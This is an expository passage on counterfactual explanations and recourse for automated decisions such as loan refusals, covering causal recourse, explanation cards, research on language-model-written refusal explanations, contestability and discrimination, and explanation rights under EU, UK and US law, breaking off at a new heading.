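In their example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The simple counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this world save 30% of their salary, so that

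balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*,

where *U* stands for everything else that affects the balance. An equation like this is part of a structural causal model, which describes how each quantity depends on the others. To predict the effect of a raise, the lender first works out this person's *U*, which is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. It then sets the salary to a new value, say $85,000, and recalculates the balance as $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. The total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The counterfactual asked for $25,000.

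Karimi and colleagues therefore propose to search for actions instead of altered applicants. Their method searches the actions *A* that a person could take for the one with the lowest cost such that *f*(*x*ₐ) ≥ *t*, where *x*ₐ is the person after the action and all its effects. If the loan applicant also saves 30% of any extra income, she needs a raise of only $12,500, compared with $20,000 if the bank ignores her savings. The equation leaves out time, however, and she would have to earn the higher salary for a while before the savings appeared.

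Side effects can also make advice fail. In another example from the paper, a farming team is told that its rice would grow better at a higher altitude. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so moving may not improve the predicted yield. A better-paid job raises a borrower's income but resets her length of employment, which a lender may also count. Karimi and colleagues prove that making just the changes listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those changes do not affect other inputs.

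One test of the causal method used a German credit dataset. A 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classified him as a risk. The nearest counterfactual, which the older approach would recommend, was to wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 people classified as risks, the older approach's advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

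These figures show what the causal method saves if its equations are right. Karimi and colleagues estimated the equations from the data with linear regression and did not check whether anyone who followed the advice got a loan. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. It also describes a method that gives recourse with high probability using only a diagram of which quantities affect which, though even that would be hard to draw for a household's finances.

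Causal reasoning is useful even without exact equations, because it separates what can change from what a person can change directly. Advice to raise a credit score leaves out the action, since the score can rise only as a result of something else, such as paying bills on time. Some actions also improve the score without making the borrower any safer. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family to raise a bank balance, which would satisfy the loan applicant's bank but mean she was already in debt when her new loan began.

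### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also work out which conclusions it supports and state them on an "explanation card". A bank can do this for a loan applicant because it can examine the model, which the applicant cannot do.

For a decision tree, the region where advice stays valid is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank's tree approves the counterfactual applicant after checking that her income is above $45,000, she is no older than 40 and her balance is above $13,500. The tree approves everyone who meets these conditions, so they define the region. A text template can turn them into a sentence: "This advice remains valid as long as your income is above $45,000, your balance is above $13,500 and you are no older than 40." The template can also include a note that the tree did not check her housing.

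The bank can then work out who else could follow the same advice. The applicant needs $10,000 more, and the approved region starts at $13,500, so the same increase works for people who now have more than $3,500. The tree rejects those with $13,500 or less, so the bank can state on the card that the advice also applies to people aged 40 or under who earn more than $45,000 and have between $3,500 and $13,500.

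One of the paper's cards is for a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset. The applicant has no savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, the advice remains valid as long as the savings are above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other possible loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The same advice applies to similar applicants younger than 26.5.

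The condition about the checking account is the most useful part. Someone who goes to a bank to open a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit, and an ordinary counterfactual would not show that this might matter. Another card advises a person to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week to receive a prediction of high income. It guarantees that result only if her education does not go beyond a master's, although most people would assume that a doctorate could only help.

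The paper's SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's heart disease prediction. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor might mistake this for proof that the model would give the first patient a higher risk if he were older, but the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

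To make the card, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to this one and plots their SHAP values against their ages. It then varies each patient's age in the model, keeping everything else fixed, and draws lines around the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor should use the plot to judge roughly how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that this card is more technical than the one for loans and hope someone will develop a simpler version.

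Both of their cards for counterfactuals explain a single decision tree, which an expert could read anyway. Cards would be more valuable for large forests and neural networks, but finding the limits is harder there because no single path determines the decision. Some regions may also be tiny. A card would at least show this, so the applicant would know not to plan two years of saving around the advice.

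Nobody has yet tested the cards on laypeople, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They cite encouraging earlier research in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand as ranges than as single points. But the card for the German loan has four paragraphs, and the applicant may stop reading after the first. Participants in Xuan's experiment rarely recognised when an explanation had given them too little information, so a card's warnings could help a lot if people read them.

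### Fixing the right reason and being refused again

The advice discussed so far comes from a calculation that checks whether the decision changes. Many explanations only give a reason for the refusal, and language models increasingly write them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows how such an explanation can be correct and still fail the person who follows it.

A family with more than $100,000 in net assets and a home it could live in applies for public housing in the United States. Under the federal rules, either the assets or the home is enough to bar it. Given the rules and the application, a small language model, Gemma-4-12B, generates an explanation that the family's assets exceed the limit and cites the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

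Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has this property if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. For example, a student who wants one kind of grant does not have recourse if she has to apply for another.

A reason, here, is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal but would not be if any of them were removed. The family has two reasons, its assets and its home. A reason can also combine facts. One rule for food assistance bars people who are studying at least half-time and do not qualify for a student exemption, and an applicant can escape it by changing either fact. To reverse a refusal, a person has to change at least one fact in every reason that applies to her. In mathematics, a set that includes at least one fact from each reason is called a hitting set. An explanation is recourse-valid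 exactly when the changeable facts it cites form a hitting set. A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a changeable fact with every other reason.

The failure can therefore be predicted from the rules before a language model writes anything. Arunkumar converted seven rule systems into programs that give exact decisions. Four control access to documents or computer systems, and the others decide on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, addressing any single reason would not have reversed the decision in at least 95% of the possible refusals with two or more reasons. In the seventh, which controls access to software projects, the reasons share a fact about the person's role, and addressing a single reason was always enough.

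Next, 20 language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals from these systems. The usual check is whether an explanation names a true reason. When only one reason applied, this check distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that did not, with an AUC of 0.93 for the smaller models. When several applied, the AUC across all 20 models was 0.49, about the same as guessing. Among the explanations that named at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person with another refusal.

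Having another language model check the explanations helped only when it was asked whether the advice would work. Three models acting as judges rated 84 to 89% of a sample of explanations as largely or entirely correct, but these ratings poorly predicted whether an explanation gave recourse. When the judges were asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, their answers predicted recourse with an AUC of 0.97 for the best judge, 0.92 for the second and 0.67 for the third.

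The most advanced models did much better than the small ones at giving recourse when several reasons applied.

| Models | Share of explanations that were recourse-valid |
|---|---|
| Small open models | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| Larger open models | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| Frontier models | 0.92 to 0.99 |

The frontier models, which had also read the full rules, fell to an average of 0.84 when four or more reasons applied. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, fell from 0.97 to 0.58 when it saw only the request and the decision.

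Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, even if the explanation never mentions that change. Arunkumar also tested the advice as written, using 13 models that addressed their explanations to the person who had made the request. Following the advice reversed the decision in 8 to 56% of cases, depending on the model. These results depend on how accurately another language model extracted the cited facts and suggested changes. A hand check of the cited facts gave the same verdict on recourse validity for 95% of 200 explanations, but nobody checked the suggested changes by hand.

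Lists of reasons are common in lending, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that these "principal reasons" explanations are well established in American credit law. They may work well in simple cases. When a refusal had a single reason, such lists helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did, according to Arunkumar's summary of *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025).

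A correctly computed counterfactual would have spared the family its second refusal, because the search continues until the decision changes. But the search has to include every rule the decision depends on. Suppose the loan applicant's bank also refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, but computes its counterfactuals from the points formula alone. An applicant with a missed payment could then save $10,000 and still be refused.

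### The cost of listing every reason

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to name all the reasons. Adding one sentence that asked for this raised recourse validity by 0.14 to 0.61 in the 14 open models that had room to improve. In a separate test of three models, asking them to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference.

The drawback is a longer and less precise explanation. For the small models, the average number of facts cited rose from 3.3 to 4.6, and for ten of the 11, a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal. Someone might then spend months fixing a problem that did not matter. Miller also found that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, and according to official guidance on American credit law, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender that follows this guidance can still leave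 an applicant unaware of a fifth reason.

Nobody has measured how people handle these longer lists. Arunkumar used six language models as stand-ins for readers and asked them which facts they would change. The models chose a set of facts that covered every reason in 1 to 4% of trials when given one reason, and in 11 to 96%, depending on the model, when given all of them. Arunkumar cautions that this is not evidence about people.

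An organisation can reduce the irrelevant facts by computing the reasons from its own rules and giving those reasons to the language model. In a test with three models, this raised average recourse validity to 0.95. Arunkumar suggests at least stating that more than one reason applies if the complete list is too long for a letter. The housing family would then have known to ask about the other reasons before giving away or spending any money.

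No list of changes will help some applicants, because some rules depend on facts they cannot change, such as a past conviction or immigration status. Among the possible refusals that have several reasons, no change the applicant could make would reverse 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. These are shares of all the combinations of facts that the programs allow, so they do not show how many real applicants are in this position. The benchmark did not measure whether language models tell people when no change will help. Someone who learns this can avoid a pointless second application and decide whether to dispute the first decision instead.

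## What must a person be told in order to challenge a decision?

The refused applicant needs a reason to think the decision was wrong if she wants to challenge it. She also needs to know what to change to get a better decision next time, and one letter may not give her both. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes these two purposes from a third, which is to show that the bank should be using the model at all.

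### Justification, recourse and contestability

Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns the model as a whole. The bank has to show that the model predicts repayment reliably, treats groups of applicants fairly and has a legitimate use. Statisticians and auditors produce most of this evidence, and nobody can reasonably expect the applicant to check it herself. She is entitled to an assurance that competent people have checked it, much as laypeople rely on scientific institutions for other kinds of knowledge.

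Recourse concerns a refused applicant's next application. It assumes she accepts that the refusal was sound and trusts that the bank's advice reflects how its model works.

Contestability applies to a decision the bank has already made. Huang and Grote define it as giving a person information she can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. The applicant and the bank are opponents. She suspects a mistake, and the bank may prefer that she not find one, because it could lose customers' trust or face a claim for damages. She also carries the burden of proof, since developers have to show that the model works in general, but she has to find the error in a particular decision.

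Huang and Grote require only that a person challenging a decision have enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The applicant has to show a serious possibility of error, but she does not have to prove that she would have repaid the loan, which nobody could do. She can also use evidence that does not come from an explanation, such as being told by the bank that the model's prediction for her was very uncertain.

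They assume that no human takes part in the decision. If a loan officer makes the final choice, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the score, since an officer can misuse a sound score or correct a bad one.

Other scholars define contestability more broadly, to include the procedures that let a human step in. Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition because an auditor judging 100,000 decisions needs different information from someone disputing one.

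### Discrimination

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, missed out on low-skilled service jobs after an algorithm used his personality test results. To build a case, he needed to know whether better results would have got him an interview. His complaint would fail if they wouldn't have, because the test would have made no difference. Even if they would have, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that helped him show this. Another candidate with the same results, who would also have got an interview with better ones, might have no such reports.

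Some counterfactuals are strong evidence by themselves. An employer that admits "if you had been white, we would have interviewed you" has given the candidate enough to demand a review.

Candidates rarely receive counterfactuals like this, because most methods for generating them are designed for recourse, which means advising people on things they can change, such as savings or qualifications. A bank that follows good practice for recourse excludes inputs a person cannot change, such as race, sex or age, from the search for counterfactuals. This also removes the evidence that would be most useful in a challenge, because the best evidence of discrimination usually concerns those inputs. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and a challenge.

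They also argue that a person should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, even if it isn't the nearest one. In their example, Kenji would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, the smallest change by the employer's measure. He would also have got it if he were white, and he can object to that however the employer measures distance.

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose an employer interviews anyone with at least 70 points, and its model adds six points for white candidates and six for men. A Black woman with 60 points would have 66 if only her race or only her sex were changed, which is still too low for an interview. If both were changed, she would have 72 and get one. For *n* characteristics with two possible values each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is three for two characteristics and 31 for five.

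A counterfactual also shows only whether a characteristic changed the outcome, so it can miss one that the model counted. Under the bank's formula, the loan applicant would have had 76 points at age 72, still short of the 86 she needed, so her age did not decide her case. Another 32-year-old with the same income and $9,000 in her account has 76 points, and at 72 she would have had exactly 86. The formula treats age the same way for both women, but only the second can show that she would have got the loan if she were older. Whether this helps her depends on how the law allows lenders to use age.

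Proxies are even harder to challenge. The invented lender deducts 15 points from residents of district D but has no input for ethnicity, so changing only an applicant's ethnicity cannot change the result. A resident without a clean repayment history has 35 points and needs 40. With an address outside D, she would have had 50. She could use that counterfactual as evidence or as advice to move. But to base a complaint on it, she has to know the ethnic makeup of D and ask whether the lender has a good reason for the deduction.

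### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model can be accurate in general, use only acceptable inputs and still be wrong about someone unusual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the hospital tells him that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation therefore gives him a reason to think the model is wrong about him, even if it is right about 95% of people.

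Thalassaemia often causes anaemia by itself, so the prediction may be correct even though the pattern behind it does not apply to Yaojun. This seems a good argument for the lower standard of evidence, because he has shown that a doctor should look at his case again but not what the doctor will find.

He also needed the right counterfactual and a fair amount of medical knowledge. Huang and Grote doubt that a hospital could automatically choose the most useful counterfactual for each patient, because it would have to know where its model goes wrong. If those errors were easy to find, the hospital would already have fixed the model.

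The loan applicant might have less trouble, because she needs to know only her own finances. If she has another $12,000 at a different bank, she can reply that her savings total $16,000, more than the $14,000 she needed. So the difficulty of this kind of challenge probably varies a good deal from one subject to another.

### Wrong data or a wrong calculation

Aisha, the last of Huang and Grote's characters, applies for a mortgage. The bank's system refuses her because her debts are too high for her income, but a clerk may have mistyped a figure, the records may be out of date, or the program may use the wrong formula. Suppose she earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 towards debts, a ratio of 30%, but the bank has recorded her payments as $2,500, a ratio of 50%. If the bank tells her it would have approved a ratio below 40%, she can spot the mistake because she knows hers is already lower.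 She couldn't spot it if the bank told her only that a larger deposit would have been enough.

An error can occur in any input, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably lead people to it. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show Aisha its record and ask her to confirm it. They are too optimistic in writing that this guarantees any error will come to light, because she might overlook a mistake. And if the fault is in the program's formula, a list of her debts and income would look correct, so the bank should also show her the figures it calculated from them.

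A person who finds an error in an assessment also needs a counterfactual, meaning what the result would have been without the error. The prisoner Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but didn't know whether it had affected his score. The company could have told him by rerunning the assessment with the right answer, without revealing its formula.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

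The organisation that made a decision usually chooses which of many true counterfactuals to send to the person affected. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for choosing explanations that serve the decision-maker's interests instead of the decision subject's. Unlike fairwashing, it can work entirely with true explanations. An employer might truthfully tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD.

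Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision went against him. Huang and Grote consider this insufficient. Inexperience may be the main reason a job candidate was rejected, but if he would have got an interview despite his inexperience had he been white, he has grounds to object.

They propose letting people choose which counterfactuals to test. A person could submit a limited number of altered applications and learn the result of each. Behm could have submitted one with a better personality test result and then one with a different race. The employer would not have controlled which counterfactuals he saw, and he could have drawn on facts that only he knew, such as his diagnosis.

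The limit is necessary because each answer reveals something about the model. If the bank returned scores, the loan applicant could work out its formula from her own score and the scores for three well-chosen alterations, since there are only three weights and a constant to find. Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but with ten of them she could narrow the balance she needs from a range of $10,000 to about $10. A competitor could copy a model this way, and outsiders might infer private facts about other people. Methods that protect privacy also depend on limiting queries, which leaves people with fewer chances to find what they need.

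People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about an unexplained headache. The patient knows more about her own life than anyone else but cannot tell which part of it is relevant. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a summary of the inputs that generally matter most to the model, and access to a case worker who knows the model, the law and earlier disputes. A case worker who had heard about Behm's illness could have told him to ask about the personality test.

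Nobody has tested this proposal on people. Some doubt is reasonable, because many of the blackjack players in Furby's experiment never moved the sliders they had. Someone who has lost a job opportunity has much more reason to try, but may also find the process intimidating. Case workers also cost money, and people with more education or better connections may learn to game a model they can query. Huang and Grote acknowledge these drawbacks and leave open how much of them is tolerable. They present their plan as one option among several, and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works without such support.

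### Is there a right to an explanation?

Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 defence of a right to explanation starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People depend on institutions for loans, jobs and benefits. To look after their own interests, they need to be able to plan around an institution's rules and to object when it treats them wrongly. An applicant who does not know why a bank refused her a loan can do neither. On this view, she needs an explanation even if the model is accurate and the decision is correct, because without one she cannot tell that the decision is correct.

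Huang and Grote report that Taylor and others object that such a right would require far more transparency than people now expect from service companies, public policy or even good science. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues raised a related worry about holding algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. A loan officer's account of a refusal may also leave out what really caused it, and nobody can inspect the officer's brain. Taylor adds that algorithmic explanations may ignore context or miss the decisive factors, and would rather assess a model's effects on society as a whole.

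The charge of a double standard is weaker in lending than elsewhere, because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, even when human staff made the decision. There is also a good reason to expect counterfactuals from a machine but not from a person. A manager cannot reliably say what she would have decided if a candidate had been white, but an employer can rerun its model in a fraction of a second with the candidate's race changed. This justifies the expense of providing counterfactuals, but not the expense of case workers.

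Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that laypeople could make much use of explanations, because interpreting them correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field. They want independent institutions to establish that models are safe, as regulators do for medicines, and the public to rely on those institutions. Grote also co-wrote the paper on contestability, an attempt to preserve a role for the individual that this approach would remove.

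The evidence on bias gives Grote and Paulo considerable support, since laypeople mostly failed to recognise proxies and it took researchers to find the bias in the hospital algorithm. But an institution that approves a mortgage model will not notice that the bank has recorded the wrong debts for Aisha. Applicants can check for such errors because they know facts about themselves that regulators don't, though they will never see the thousands of decisions in which regulators can look for patterns.

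### What the law requires in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 22 also entitles them to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Scholars have disagreed about whether these provisions give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision or only to general information about the system.

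In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what a person must be told in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to recent-ecl's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she would be unlikely to understand it. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

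That suggestion comes close to recommending counterfactuals, but the company would still choose which data to vary. The ruling goes further on secrecy, because a company cannot settle the matter itself by declaring its formula secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that thinks the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which balances the interests of both sides.

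The Consumer Credit Directive has more specific rules for loans. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) identifies Article 18(8) of the directive as the central provision on explaining credit scores. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask for a review. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

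The directive also covers more decisions than the GDPR does. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's judges ruled that an agency's score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR only if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The directive requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. Górski notes that the content of the explanation remains vague, since "logic" could mean anything from a list of the data used to the full mathematical formula.

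Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, even when a human makes the final decision. The person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also lists credit scoring as high-risk, but Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski therefore concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. It might still apply to loans outside that directive, such as mortgages, when the GDPR does not apply either.

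The date from which people can use Article 86 is uncertain. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86, so formally the right already applies. But the postponed rules include the one that classifies these systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no system has that status yet.

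Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the amended Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that companies can also keep selling copies of an older system if its design stays the same. An employer that installs a hiring model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe rejected candidates an explanation under Article 86.

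### Britain and the United States

Britain rewrote its version of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in 2025. Under the new Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give that person information about it. It must also let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The article does not specify how detailed the information must be.

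In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation apply no matter how the lender reached its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty, and that they could not tick a reason on a standard form unless it was the real one. The Bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, but the statute and the regulation remained in force.

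The reasons can be very short. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant would have little basis for a challenge. But if the lender relied on a credit report, the separate Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and allows her to dispute any errors. This is close to what Huang and Grote recommend for Aisha, though it covers only the report, not the lender's other data.

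| Rule | Who can use it | What the organisation must provide | What the person can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences | Obtain human intervention, give her view, contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and effects | Give her view, request a review |
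| AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing further under this article |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Information about the decision | Make representations, obtain human intervention, contest |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Anyone refused credit, by a person or a machine | The specific principal reasons, at least on request | Nothing further under this rule |

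None of these rules expressly lets the applicant choose which counterfactuals to test.

### Legal reasons and technical explanations

Górski argues that technical explanations cannot give consumers what these laws promise. A lender may disclose weights or SHAP values and comply on paper, while the applicant learns nothing she can use. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and wants lenders to provide a justification for each decision. (The word has a different meaning here than in Huang and Grote's work, where it concerns the use of the model as a whole.)

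The argument relies on an old distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how she defends it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the relevant law and connect them with an argument, not to describe how her neurons fired or her mind wandered during the hearing. She also cannot justify a decision just by saying that an expert witness reached the same conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit agency's score.

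Courts have often required companies to disclose only general information about their systems. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors in its system, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights can mislead people about their own cases. Income might carry half the weight overall, but a particular applicant might have been refused because of a poor credit history. Technical explanations can confuse even professionals outside machine learning. Górski and a colleague showed people with legal training the passages that an AI system had marked as important to its classification, and the participants were unsure how to interpret them.

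A justification from the loan applicant's bank might read, "We lend only to customers who could keep up their payments for six months without an income. Your payments would be $1,000 a month, and you have $4,000." She could dispute the payment amount, the savings figure or the rule itself. This would help her much more than a message that her balance had lowered her score by 30 points.

It would also be untrue, because the bank's formula contains no six-month rule, and the bank would have approved her with the same $4,000 if she had earned $70,000. This is the main danger in separating the defence of a decision from its cause. A judge's written reasons have legal force because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. A bank's reasons offer similar protection only if the refusal no longer stands when they turn out to be wrong.

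In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Górski cites, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a COMPAS score in sentencing, partly because the judge had given separate reasons for the sentence. The defendant was given those reasons, but he could not find out how the company behind COMPAS had calculated his score or whether it was wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, officials relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families, and could give no reason for their decisions beyond the computer's output.

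Górski would add a legal justification to the technical explanation rather than replace it, which is a milder thesis than the paper's title suggests. Keeping the technical explanation seems right, because someone in Behm's position needs to know what actually lowered his chances. An employer with a discriminatory model can easily find a respectable reason for rejecting him.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

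In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ask which technical methods could best support the explanations the Act requires. They interpret Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable, short and somewhat resistant to manipulation, and they rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property.

The overall score is the average of three group scores (faithfulness, robustness and brevity), each of which is the average of that group's ratings after dividing them by five. The table compares SHAP with DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. The overall figure for DiCE is calculated from the ratings using this formula.

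| Group | Requirement | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Includes only inputs that influenced the output | 5 | 5 |
| Faithfulness | Leaves out no input that influenced it | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | Changes little when the case changes little | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness | Resists manipulation (half weight) | 4 | 4 |
| Brevity | Uses few inputs | 3 | 4 |
| | Overall, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

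SHAP has the highest overall score of the ten methods for Article 86. Changing the legal weights of the individual requirements by up to 0.2 did not change which methods ranked highest. But the result depends on giving the three groups equal weight. If brevity counted twice as much as each of the other two, SHAP would score 0.75, just behind Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, at 0.76. That weighting might well be better for a layperson.

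The ratings are rough. Sovrano and colleagues began with estimates from ChatGPT and revised all of them after checking the research on each method. They warn that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another and do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's score of 4 for resisting manipulation looks too high given Slack and colleagues' work on disguising discriminatory models. Resistance to manipulation matters more in a dispute than in a laboratory, because the lender that produces the explanation is also the applicant's opponent.

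Sovrano and colleagues deliberately leave out how an organisation presents an explanation because, they argue, the law mainly concerns its content and a reasonable level of clarity. They suggest adding counterfactuals or simple rules to SHAP for readers who need a shorter explanation. None of their ratings measures whether a person could find grounds for a challenge. A SHAP chart for Aisha could be completely faithful to the bank's model even if the data used to assess her included debts she does not have.

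## Can a language model provide the explanation?

Few borrowers can read a SHAP chart, and a bank would need a large staff to write every borrower a personal letter. A language model can write one in seconds. It can also answer the borrower's questions, and a lender might even let it make the loan decision. Errors enter at different points in each of these three uses.

| What the language model does | In the loan case | What can go wrong |
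|---|---|---|
| Rewrites another method's output | It turns the applicant's SHAP values into a letter | The SHAP values may misdescribe the bank's model, or the letter may misdescribe the SHAP values |
| Answers follow-up questions | It tells her what a raise would change | It may run the wrong calculation or misreport the result |
| Explains its own output | It reads her application, refuses it and gives a reason | The reason may have played no part in the refusal |

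### Turning a chart into a letter

Suppose the bank's applicants have an average balance of $12,000, an average income of $55,000 and an average age of 44. Their average score under the bank's formula is 24 + 55 + 11 = 90. The refused applicant scored 66, and SHAP divides the difference into −16 for her balance, −5 for her income and −3 for her age. Given these numbers, a language model might write, "The main reason for our decision was your account balance. With so little put aside, you could miss payments if you lost your job."

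The first sentence matches the SHAP values, but the second has no basis in them, because the formula contains nothing about losing a job. The language model added the job loss from its general knowledge of how people get into debt. A program could check that each letter names the right inputs in the right order, but it would have more trouble detecting an invented cause. If a bank employee pasted the refusal into a chatbot and asked for the reason without supplying SHAP values, the whole letter would be a guess.

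In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how people respond to such text. They showed 128 people seven charts that explained models, including one about credit risk. Everyone saw each chart once by itself and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, people's rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most.

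Truss and colleagues didn't test what participants had understood, and they acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. Their instructions to the language model are another reason for caution, because they asked it to end by describing how the chart helps users, including any relevant improvements in accuracy. In the text about faulty circuit boards, participants therefore read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be a good reason to trust the system, and a bank's letter praising its own model would probably raise trust too, but neither would explain a prediction.

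In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn SHAP values for house price predictions into short stories. Of the two kinds of story they tested, 76.4% of respondents rated one more comprehensible than the usual charts, and 74.3% rated the other more comprehensible. Their system also conceals sensitive data and details of the model. That would suit a lender, but a borrower who was refused a loan may want those details. In a 2025 study summarised by Truss and colleagues, Martens and colleagues also generated stories from SHAP values and counterfactuals, and asked users how convincing they were. A story that misreported the SHAP values might be rated just as comprehensible or convincing.

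### Plausible and faithful explanations

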